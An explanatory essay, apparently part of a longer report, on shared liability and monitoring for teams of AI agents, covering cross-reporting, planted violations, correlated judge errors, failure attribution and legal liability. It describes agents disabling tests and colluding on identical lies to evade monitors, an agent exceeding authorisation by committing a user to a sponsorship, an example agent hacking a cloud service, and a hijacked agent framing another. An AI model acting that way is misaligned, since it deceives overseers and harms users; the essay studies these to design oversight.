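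If agents are penalised for contradicting each other, an agent that expects the other to lie does best to tell the same lie. The penalty can also deter an honest agent from reporting something its colleague may have missed. Suppose the operator asks two agents whether the payment code contains a disabled test, and takes 50 from each if they disagree. One agent has found the test, but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other has. If it tells the truth, it expects to lose 0.8 × 50 = 40. If it denies finding the test, it expects to lose 10. Penalising contradictions therefore works best for facts that every agent has seen, such as which agent last edited a file.

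Villagers often have this kind of shared knowledge about each other's harvests and businesses. Rai and Sjostrom (2004), in *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?*, asked how a bank could use it. Ideally, a borrower whose project succeeded would help one whose project failed, but villagers can't write contracts with each other that cover every case, so the successful borrower may refuse. If the bank asks for reports, the unsuccessful borrower can reveal that the other had the money to help, which strengthens her bargaining position. Rai and Sjostrom show that a lender can't achieve the ideal outcome without such reports, and the 2002 version of the paper concludes that joint liability alone is not enough.

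Rai and Sjostrom's scheme withstands collusion against the bank when borrowers can coordinate what they tell it but can't bind each other to a deal for every outcome. Laffont and Rey let borrowers make any side agreement they like, and found that the bank then gains nothing by questioning them. It's unclear which kind of borrower AI agents resemble more. Copies of one model may not even need an agreement, since they are likely to settle on the same lie independently.

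The bank also knows when somebody has failed to repay. Cross-reporting is useful to an operator who likewise knows that something has gone wrong, such as customers' payments failing, and needs to find out which agent caused it. It is much less useful for discovering a violation that nobody outside the team suspects, because if five agents all deny having seen anything, their reports don't contradict each other.

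### Planted violations

If the operator relies on one agent to review the others, something must also check the reviewer. A second reviewer would need a third, and so on. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, found a way to avoid this.

In an example from Rahman's 2010 working paper, a restaurant owner named Ann hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her if money is missing. Whether she pays him for reporting that money is missing or for reporting that all is well, he can make the report without counting. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

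Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports missing money, and on other nights only if he reports that none is missing. Suppose Bob dislikes the effort of counting as much as losing 1, and Ann takes money one night in ten. She pays 11 for a correct report of missing money and 1.2 for a correct report that none is missing.

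| What Bob does | Average gain per night |
|---|---|
| Counts and tells the truth | 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 11 − 1 = 1.18 |
| Always reports that all is well | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 |
| Always reports missing money | 0.1 × 11 = 1.10 |

Bob now earns most by doing his job. The method becomes expensive if Ann rarely takes money, because the payment for noticing has to be at least the cost of counting divided by the fraction of nights on which she takes some. If she does so one night in a hundred, the payment has to be at least 100 times the cost of counting.

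The working paper lists many real uses of the same idea. American airport security adds images of bombs to inspectors' screens, police departments leave wallets of marked money near patrol officers, and shops hire mystery customers. An operator could likewise disable a test in some of the code it sends for review, and restore the test before release. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, the operator also learns that its checks stop about 80 per cent of violations of that kind.

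Taken literally, Ann's deal would deny Bob his pay for discovering a real theft. An operator can avoid this by looking at the code and paying the reviewer for any disabled test it points out.

Planted violations might also solve part of the concealment problem. Suppose the operator announces that it sometimes disables a test itself, and that it will penalise all five agents 100 if none of them reports it. An agent that finds a disabled test doesn't know whether a colleague or the operator was responsible. Say that half of all disabled tests are plants, and that the operator finds 20 per cent of the real ones without help. If the other agents stay silent, the choice looks like this:

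| | The test is a plant | The test is a real violation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Report it | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Reporting is now the better choice for an agent, even without leniency. If real violations occur in one job out of twenty, the operator would have to plant a disabled test in about the same share of jobs, which seems manageable. But agents must not be able to tell planted violations from real ones, and an agent that can read the code's edit history might see that the operator disabled the test.

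Rahman admits that such schemes are vulnerable to collusion. In another version of the model, the principal secretly asks a worker to slack off, and the worker could tell the monitor. An operator should therefore plant violations itself instead of asking the payment agent to do it. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, is more pessimistic about monitors who check each other in a chain. If neighbours can bargain away punishments, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. But Strulovici assumes the monitors have no ethical motives. The two Claude models in Ozer and colleagues' experiment usually reported a teammate's cheating for no reward, so training may provide some of the honesty that payments can't.

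### How much does a second checker add?

Even honest agents may overlook the same violation, and how often they do depends on how much their errors overlap. If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of violations and their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the share that both miss is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses panels of AI judges to validate product labels for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The table applies these figures to the example from the theory of monitoring, in which the first check is worth 2 to the agent that makes it and costs 0.2.

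| Correlation between errors | Violations both miss | Value of the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0% | 0.40 |
| 0.34 (different families) | 9.4% | 0.26 |
| 0.53 (same family) | 12.5% | 0.19 |
| 0.8 (mostly shared) | 16.8% | 0.08 |

A second check by a model from another family is worth its cost of 0.2, but one by a model from the same family falls just short. The correlations between models' errors on product labels may not carry over to code review. Still, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern when two AI judges reviewed harmful agent actions. Each judge missed 10.5 per cent of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1 per cent.

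Larger panels don't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges, which is 2.2 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. By the same formula, the payment agent's four colleagues would be worth about 1.5 independent checkers if they came from one family and their errors had a correlation of 0.53.

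Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second checker therefore has fewer mistakes to catch but is more likely to miss those that remain.

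This evidence comes mostly from difficult or ambiguous questions. Kohli, for example, deliberately included items on which people disagree. A disabled test is easier to recognise, and Vaid's reviewing agents rejected nearly every cheat. Shared blind spots are therefore likely to matter most for subtle violations, such as a test that still runs but no longer checks anything important.

### Judges that favour their own kind

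A reviewer may also be too generous to work that resembles its own. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favouritism, when a reviewer marks a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer. In their data, reviewers therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the reviewer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine AI judges all gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct but only 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

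A model's bias towards its own work is hard to measure, because the model may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by having 20 models choose between answers of nearly equal quality. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and were sometimes more biased. But the bias isn't universal, since some models in *UDA* (2025) rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

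Asking judges narrower questions can reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues cut it by 31.5 per cent on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of picking an overall winner. A reviewer that has to state whether every original test still runs has less scope to be lenient than one that only has to approve the code. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges still favoured models from their own family when scoring answers against a fixed list of criteria.

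### Mixing the team

The obvious remedy is to have a different model review the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 items, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted faults. According to the records, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7 per cent of the faults, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

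How the operator combines the agents' answers also affects how many violations it catches. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for 24 known faults in tests of AI agents. Together they found 20, but a majority found only 11, fewer than the 13 that the best single model found. An operator that wants to catch rare violations should therefore let one agent's report trigger a check, as the reliability score does for a newcomer, instead of waiting for a majority, though it will have more false alarms to investigate. The operator could also give more weight to reviewers that tend to make different mistakes from the agent under review, which improved accuracy in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026).

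Mixing models can bring back dishonest reports if the agents belong to competing companies. Each company would gain from blaming the other's agent for a violation, as the marketing agents gained from reporting their competitors. An operator can avoid this by renting different models and running them all itself, so that no agent works for a rival.

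## When is punishing the group better than finding the culprit?

If the operator can trace a disabled test to the agent that disabled it, the operator can penalise only that agent instead of all five. Which is better depends on how reliable the trace is, how much it costs, and how much it matters if the operator penalises an innocent agent.

Human authorities face the same choice. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2023) describes a rape case in Michigan where DNA evidence pointed to a pair of identical twins. Nobody could establish which twin was guilty, and both remained free. By contrast, police arrested more than 200 people at a protest during the 2017 US presidential inauguration, and prosecutors tried to hold dozens of them responsible for windows that a handful had smashed. Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges after a series of defeats in court.

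### The economics of punishing everyone

Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, gives a simple version of the model he developed with Segerson. One unknown member of a group of n has broken a rule. Let B be the benefit of punishing the offender and k the cost of punishing an innocent member. Punishing the whole group is certain to reach the offender and requires no investigation, so it is worth

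B − (n − 1) × k

An authority that looks for the culprit spends c on the investigation and punishes one member, who is the right one with probability a. This is worth

a × B − (1 − a) × k − c

Group punishment is therefore better when

(1 − a) × B + c > (n − 2 + a) × k

Punishing the group is better when the disadvantages of investigating outweigh the extra harm that group punishment does to the innocent. Investigating uses resources, and the offender may escape. Let B be the benefit of punishing the offender and k the harm of punishing one innocent agent. With five agents and a trace that uses no resources and is right nine times in ten, group punishment is better only if B is more than 39 times k. If the trace is no better than picking an agent at random, B only has to be more than 4 times k. If punishing the innocent does no harm, group punishment is better whenever the trace is imperfect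 or uses resources.

Miceli and Segerson show that the choice also depends on the purpose of the punishment. They find that individual punishment is better suited to deterrence, even though group punishment threatens more people, and that group punishment is better suited to fairness.

If the aim is deterrence, the authority can make up for a poor chance of finding the offender by raising the penalty. Suppose it imposes a penalty of 500 on one of five agents, chosen at random, instead of 100 on each. Under either rule, the offender expects to lose 100 and the four innocent agents expect to lose 400 in total. The two rules are equally good, so individual punishment is better whenever an investigation is worth its cost.

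If the authority wants the penalty to fit the offence, it can't charge one agent 500 for an offence that deserves 100. Punishing the group can then be better than finding the culprit, but only if detection is poor. Miceli and Segerson think this explains why group punishment was common in ancient societies, which cared about proportionate revenge and had no detectives.

In Dillbary and Miceli's model, the authority chooses how many people to punish, and each person can lose only a limited amount. Suppose an operator wants the offender to expect to lose 100 but has no idea which of five agents is guilty. If each agent can lose up to 500, penalising one at random is enough. If each can lose only 250, the operator has to penalise two, and if each can lose only 100, all five. Group punishment is therefore a remedy for offenders who are judgment-proof (unable to pay the full penalty). But if a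 trace identifies the right agent nine times in ten, the penalty needed for a single suspect falls to 111, which even a fairly poor agent may be able to pay.

When wrongful punishment has a cost, their advice to an authority interested only in deterrence is to shrink the group and raise the penalty until it reaches either a single suspect or the largest possible penalty. (They stress that they are explaining group punishment, not recommending it.)

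These models leave out most of what shared liability is supposed to do. Dillbary and Miceli set aside its use in getting information from the group, and neither of their models includes colleagues who prevent violations. The models show that a group penalty is usually a wasteful way to deter the offender, but it could still be worth using if it turns the other members into monitors, as Levinson argues.

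### How much monitoring would justify the burden?

In the coding team, a penalty of 100 on each agent takes a total of 400 from the four innocent ones. If the operator instead penalises only the agent that a trace identifies, and the trace is wrong one time in ten, innocent agents lose a total of 10 on average. The group rule has to make up the difference of 390 by preventing violations that individual liability would not.

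Suppose 100 violations would occur under individual liability, each doing damage of 1,000, and the operator finds them all. Including the losses of innocent agents, the total cost is 100 × 1,010 = 101,000. Each violation costs 1,400 under the group rule, so the total is lower only if there are 72 violations or fewer, which means shared liability has to prevent at least 28 of the 100.

In that comparison, the offender's expected penalty is smaller under individual liability, 90 instead of 100. To correct for this, the table uses a higher individual penalty, so that the offender expects to lose 100 under both rules. The last three columns show what share of violations the group rule must prevent to break even.

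| Trace names the right agent | Individual penalty | Average loss to innocent agents | Damage of 100 | Damage of 1,000 | Damage of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111 | 11 | 78% | 28% | 3.7% |
| 70% | 143 | 43 | 71% | 26% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 60% | 21% | 2.9% |
| 20% (random) | 500 | 400 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice depends much more on the damage a violation causes than on the accuracy of the trace. Even a trace that is wrong half the time punishes innocent agents only a quarter as much as the group rule does. If a violation does 10,000 in damage, a small improvement in monitoring is enough to justify the group rule, but for minor violations the rule would have to prevent most of them. However, the most damaging violations may also be irreversible, and concealment is most dangerous in those cases.

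Nobody has measured how many violations a shared penalty prevents among AI agents. For comparison, cheating in Wu and Bayer's contest fell from 61 to 53 per cent, or by about an eighth, in the better of the two results for shared liability. An effect of that size would justify the group rule for damage of 10,000 but not for damage of 1,000.

If the operator finds only half of all violations, it punishes innocent agents half as often, and the break-even point for damage of 1,000 drops from 28 to 16 per cent. But the agents also have half as much incentive to check each other.

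### Who loses when software pays?

The calculation treats a point lost by an innocent agent as being as bad as a point of damage. That weight is reasonable for people, and perhaps too low, but for software the right weight depends on what the penalty is and who bears it.

Deducting a point that exists only in an agent's instructions may harm nobody. If the penalty is a deposit, the company that put up the money loses it. If the operator suspends the agents, it loses the work of the four that did nothing wrong, and its users wait longer for their shop. A lower score in training discourages whatever the innocent agents were doing, including honest work, so operators and users may end up with worse agents.

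A forfeited deposit moves money from one party to another, but a suspension destroys value. Miceli represents this as an extra loss for each person punished, so the total is five times as high when the authority punishes five people instead of one.

If an operator counts a point lost by an innocent agent as a tenth of a point of damage, it can read the table one column further to the right. With damage of 1,000 and a 90 per cent accurate trace, the group rule then has to prevent only about 4 per cent of violations. If the operator gives those losses no weight, the group rule has to prevent only one extra violation.

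Shared liability is easier to justify for AI agents than for people, since it is possible to design a penalty that hurts no person. But if nobody loses anything from the penalty, it may not change what the agents do. If software can itself be harmed, the burden on innocent agents matters more.

### How often can an operator find the right agent?

The most encouraging figure comes from *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025), which simulated networks of up to 500 agents. Its system keeps a tamper-evident record of the agents' interactions and estimates which earlier events influenced later ones. When 10 per cent of the agents could misbehave in any way, the system's top-ranked suspect correctly identified the culprit 97 per cent of the time on average. However, these agents learned by reinforcement in two simulated tasks and did not use ordinary language to argue, plan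 or write code.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard test for teams of language models, a collection of logs from 127 systems in which experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The decisive step is usually the earliest one that, if corrected, would have led to success. At first, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.

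Later work improved on this. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 new failures with complete records of what every agent received as well as what it wrote. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traced errors backwards from the failure, picked up to four suspects, and had a model judge whether correcting each one's mistake would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) followed the points where one agent handed work to another and cut out repeated text, which also made the analysis cheaper.

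| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Original logs, best early methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built teams | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, automatically generated teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Luo, Ling and Fang, original logs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo, Ling and Fang, longer logs, two cheaper models | about 52% | 22–24% |

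A trace that names the wrong agent only 10% of the time would be more accurate than any in these tests. A more realistic error rate is about 30% for short jobs and about 50% for long ones, where the logs averaged 156 steps. Some agents are probably wrongly blamed more than others. An early mistake often becomes visible only in a later agent's work, so an agent that passes on other agents' mistakes may be blamed repeatedly.

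Better records make it easier to find the culprit. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the records, accuracy fell from about 66 to 54 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and from 30 to 17 per cent for identifying the faulty step. Rerunning parts of the job raised accuracy by only 1 point for the agent and 3 points for the step.

All of these tests on language models concern failed tasks, not broken rules. Finding which agent disabled a test should be much easier, since the edit history normally shows who changed the file. It is harder to establish whether the orchestrator's instructions led the agent to do it. The agents can also interfere with the evidence. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents in agent systems, points out that "the record is produced by the suspects".

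### When there is no single culprit

Even experts may not agree on who was responsible. In the data for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), annotators could reasonably disagree about which steps had caused a failure because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that misses a mistake it was supposed to catch, not the agent that made the mistake. Under that rule, the culprit in the coding team could be the reviewer of the payment code.

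Punishing the group can be better when more than one agent is responsible for a failure, which is often the case. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, studied teams in which three agents solved school mathematics problems and a fourth was responsible for combining their answers correctly, alongside a planner and a verifier. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the combining agent were joint causes. A method that names only one culprit would let the other off in all 138.

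Sometimes nobody is to blame. Du and Chen tested AI judges on simulated robot accidents that no agent had caused, and the judges named a culprit every time, although they could have answered "none". An operator that relies on such a judge will penalise agents for accidents they did not cause.

*HANSARD* describes the opposite problem, attribution laundering, in which agents spread a harmful act so thinly that no single contribution makes a difference. Suppose the shop's code goes live if three of the five agents approve it, and all five knowingly approve faulty code. The code would still have gone live if any one of them had voted against it. If an agent is liable only when its own act changed the outcome, all five escape liability. Penalising the whole group is right in this case, and it punishes no innocent agent.

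Du and Chen's own method handles such cases by giving each agent a degree of responsibility. If k other acts would have to change before an agent's act became decisive, that agent's degree is 1 / (k + 1). Each of the five voters gets 1/3, because two other votes would have to change before that voter's could decide the outcome.

The method also requires determining whether each agent had a duty, breached it, and helped cause the harm. If the payment agent disables the test, the reviewer approves the code without reading it, and the other three agents have no part in either, only the payment agent and the reviewer pay. This rule falls between individual and shared liability, and it still gives the agent responsible for checking a reason to check.

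Who is found culpable depends heavily on how the operator defines the agents' duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the facts the same, a different finding resulted in about 70 per cent of cases. An operator would need to write the duties down before anything goes wrong, because otherwise it could choose them afterwards to blame whomever it prefers.

### Is it fair to the other members?

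The oldest objection to shared liability is that it unfairly penalises people who neither did wrong nor could have prevented it. Defenders usually deny that shared liability penalises such people. Miceli observes that modern group punishment tends to occur where people see the other members as partly guilty, for example because they are shielding the offender.

His example is a 1944 California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard*, in which a patient was injured during an operation and couldn't prove who had done it. The court let him collect from several of the medical staff jointly. Some of them presumably knew what had happened, and their silence left him without proof.

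This reply covers only members who know something. A coding agent that never had access to the payment code isn't shielding anyone. Miceli and Segerson also point out that members can escape the penalty by handing somebody over, even if that isn't the offender. Miceli expects offenders to be safest in very large groups, where they can hide, and in very small ones, where loyalty protects them. He therefore favours groups of moderate size that don't last long. Agent teams that an operator assembles for one job and then disbands would at least be short-lived.

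A narrower objection is that colleagues may owe each other some supervision, but not supervision they are unable to provide. Shared liability penalises even members who could neither see nor stop the violation, which can't improve monitoring. Mohsen and Naumov's definition suggests a rule that avoids this by penalising only members who could have prevented the violation. If only two of the payment agent's four colleagues can read and block its code, innocent agents pay a total of 200 per violation instead of 400. For damage of 1,000 and a trace that is right nine times in ten, the group rule then has to prevent only 16 violations in 100, instead of 28, to do as well as punishing the traced culprit. With a single designated reviewer, it has to prevent about 8.

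This is the best of the replies because the operator loses nothing by it. However, an agent that can choose its own permissions would then be safest if it gave up access to its colleagues' work, so the operator has to assign access itself.

Shared liability can also be unfair to good agents that end up with bad colleagues. Suppose the operator finds every violation and penalises every member 100 for each one. An agent that commits a violation in 1 per cent of jobs expects to lose 5 per job if its four colleagues are equally careful. It expects to lose 41 if they each commit a violation in 10 per cent of jobs, although its own conduct is the same. People can sometimes avoid this by choosing better partners, but an agent usually works wherever the operator puts it.

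Group penalties can also hurt an operator that uses them to decide which agents to keep, because it may discard a good agent for having been in a bad team. The operator can avoid this by keeping a separate record of what each agent did, but that requires attribution, and an operator with good attribution has less need of the group penalty.

Group punishment can also make agents too cautious. Suppose an agent earns 2 when it approves a colleague's code and loses 100 if the code turns out to contain a violation. It should refuse to approve any code it thinks has more than about a 2 per cent chance of containing one. If the violation would do only 20 in damage, and finished code is worth 50 to the operator, most of these refusals are mistakes. The operator can reduce them by bringing the penalty closer to the actual damage and by penalizing agents for blocking sound code.

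Collective liability can make people more careful, but Dillbary found that it can also make them less careful and lead those who know the culprit to lie. Dillbary and Miceli summarise this earlier work.

### One saboteur

If an attacker takes over the payment agent and makes it disable a test, that agent loses 100 under individual liability. Under shared liability, its four colleagues also lose a total of 400. If the penalty is suspension, an attacker can shut down the whole team by hijacking one agent, which a competitor might want to do.

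The danger grows with the size of the team. If each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, about 5 per cent of teams of five and 18 per cent of teams of twenty have at least one compromised agent.

Sabotage is still possible under individual liability, but it is harder because the saboteur has to make another agent look guilty. Du and Chen describe an attacker that waits for a message from the agent it wants to frame, then issues a harmful command that cites the message. If the message never comes, the attacker does no harm. The harm would not have happened without the message, so a perfectly accurate record will show that the framed agent was one of its causes.

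Du and Chen prove that, whatever the attacker does, their method finds such a victim culpable only if the victim's own signed messages show that it breached its duties. The proof assumes that nobody has stolen the agents' signing keys, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that the operator can rerun the incident exactly. Applying the same test to a group penalty would protect the other members, but the penalty would then no longer fall on the whole group.

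An operator could instead waive the shared penalty whenever an outsider has taken over an agent. That protects the team from its competitors, but it gives every member a reason to pass off an ordinary violation as a hijacking. The operator would have to tell the two apart, which again requires good attribution.

### Can the team itself be the offender?

Most of the fairness objections assume that one agent acted and the others are bystanders. The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed in *Q&A*, argues that some groups are agents in their own right. To qualify, a group must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public space doesn't.

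List's view matters most where there is a responsibility gap, meaning that a group has caused harm that nobody can trace to particular individuals. The law often fills this gap by holding a company liable even if no employee or manager is. List suggests corporate liability as a template for AI, though he doesn't claim that all of it carries over.

Five coding agents with a common plan, a shared memory and an orchestrator might count as one agent under his conditions, but five copies working on unrelated tasks under the same account would not. If the team is an agent and it disabled the test, penalising it doesn't punish one party for what another did.

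That is a good reason to hold the team liable, but a weaker one for penalising every member. When a court fines a company, the company pays from its own assets, and the court doesn't also fine each employee. List's argument therefore supports a single penalty on something the team shares, such as a deposit or the right to release code. He leaves open how to sanction an AI group, which may have no assets to take.

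A common deposit would also punish innocent members less. If the team loses 100 in total, its four innocent members lose at most 80 between them instead of 400. But like any split penalty, it gives each member less reason to check.

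## Should the companies behind the agents be jointly liable instead?

A team of AI agents may have no assets to take, but the companies behind it do. A company can also retrain its model, restrict the model's tools, or stop its agents from working with a partner's agents. A fine can therefore deter a company even if it wouldn't deter its agents.

The law already makes companies jointly liable for harm they cause together. A 2025 proposal would go further and make AI companies pay for catastrophes they had no part in.

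### When agents from several companies cause harm

Suppose a clinic's booking agent, built by company X, sends a patient's details to company Y's prescription agent, which calls company Z's agent to place the order. The patient gets the wrong drug and falls ill, which costs them $1,000,000 in medical bills and lost earnings. A court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to X, 30 per cent to Y and 10 per cent to Z.

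If the three are jointly and severally liable, Z may have to pay the whole million and then try to recover $900,000 from the other two. If X is bankrupt, Y and Z must cover its share. Z therefore has a reason to find out in advance how X's agent behaves and whether X could pay. It can also refuse to connect its agent to X's, or insist on tests and insurance first. Among people, too, shared liability worked best when those who paid could step in before the harm was done.

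But the patient first has to show that each company contributed to the harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has long been able to divide liability among several parties, but lacks a principled way to separate what an agent did from what its users did. Yao suggests using the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one reported case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which he had not authorised.

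When one company's agent calls another's, such a log often doesn't exist. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes three resulting gaps in the law:

- The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts. If X's agent selects Y's agent during the job, it is unclear whether X counts as the assembler.
- The rules that make an employer answer for an employee require somebody who authorised the work. Here no human chose this combination of agents, and the clinic may not even know which ones took part.
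- Joint liability requires evidence of what each party contributed, and most systems don't record what agents pass to each other.

Existing law may partly fill the second gap. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that a person or company can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly. They think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely once that agent starts choosing others. The clinic could then be liable for failing to supervise a chain of agents it didn't select.

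Anita Srinivasan recommends mandatory records of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and an explicit rule for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer can show otherwise.

### California, the European Union and Singapore

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the company may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that somebody else was at fault. It can therefore still blame the company behind another agent.

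California also limits joint liability. The California Supreme Court has explained that every defendant at fault once had to cover the shares of those who didn't pay. In 1986, voters ended this for harms such as pain and suffering. Each defendant now pays only its own share of those damages (*Civil Code section 1431.2*, Public.Law). If the patient is also awarded $500,000 for pain, Z owes $50,000 of it, and the patient loses X's $300,000 share if X is bankrupt. California has continued to pass AI laws, and *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September 2026.

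The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects even if they weren't careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must still prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but a court must presume either one if proving it is excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely.

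A manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it integrates or connects, or allows others to connect. Merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as permission. If X chose Y's agent as a partner, X would probably be liable for defects in that agent. If X's agent found Y's on its own through an open protocol, X might not be liable, though Y would still be liable for a defect in its own product.

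The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. It compensates only people, not businesses. If a disabled test in an online shop exposes customers' card numbers, the directive doesn't cover most of the damage.

The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the existing AI Act was enough.

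Singapore has no general product liability law that covers AI, so victims rely mainly on contracts and on negligence claims, which require showing that somebody failed to take reasonable care. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes discussions among more than 20 lawyers and other experts. In their main example, a user named Alice tells an agent to book a popular class. The agent can't open the document with her details because the cloud service is down for maintenance, so it hacks the service and exposes other people's data.

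The group recognised that everyone in such a case might have taken reasonable care, leaving nobody liable for negligence. It considered letting victims claim from any of a defined set of companies, such as the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the company that deployed it. These companies would then divide the compensation according to how much control each had. One company could pay first so that victims don't have to wait for the others to settle their shares.

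Some members objected that joint liability would treat careful and careless companies alike and expose them to unlimited claims. Capping damages, or limiting how many steps liability extends along the chain of companies, would reduce the exposure. The paper doesn't recommend a particular rule.

### Making rivals pay the excess

All of these rules cover companies with some connection to the harm. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making frontier firms, which develop the most capable models, liable even without such a connection. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate each firm's riskiness from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

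In a hypothetical example with invented figures, three firms called Alder, Birch and Cedar are jointly liable. Cedar causes $110 billion of damage but can pay only $20 billion, which leaves $90 billion for the other two. Alder's risk score is twice Birch's, so Alder pays $60 billion and Birch pays $30 billion.

| Firm | Most it can pay | Risk score | Payment for Cedar's catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
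| Alder | $100 billion | 50 | $60 billion |
| Birch | $60 billion | 25 | $30 billion |
| Cedar | $20 billion | 25 | $20 billion |

Suppose a safety measure costing $200 million a year would cut the annual chance of this catastrophe from 1 to 0.5 per cent. It would prevent expected damage of $550 million a year but save Cedar only $100 million, because Cedar can't lose more than $20 billion. Cedar is judgment-proof beyond that amount, so it won't pay for the measure.

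Under Friedman's rule, the measure is also worth $300 million a year to Alder and $150 million to Birch. Alder could pay for it and still benefit. Alder could also share its own safety tools with Cedar. Friedman expects firms to do this because sharing software doesn't use it up.

Cedar's own incentive hasn't changed, though, because it still stands to lose $20 billion. All the additional deterrence depends on Alder and Birch being able to see the danger and act on it. Birch might also free-ride, since it would prefer Alder to pay. If the measure cost $400 million, it would still be worthwhile overall, but no firm would buy it alone, so they would need an agreement.

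Friedman also hopes to slow the race between AI firms. A firm that spends more on safety risks falling behind competitors that don't, even if they would all prefer a slower pace. Sharing liability gives each firm a reason to want its competitors to be careful, and makes an agreement to slow down more attractive. But it doesn't remove the reward for being first, and if Alder slows down alone, it still pays when Cedar's system fails.

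The payments also depend on a court finding Cedar liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), says American courts are unlikely to hold AI developers liable without evidence of negligence. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would remove that obstacle for catastrophic harm by making frontier developers strictly liable, or liable without proof of fault.

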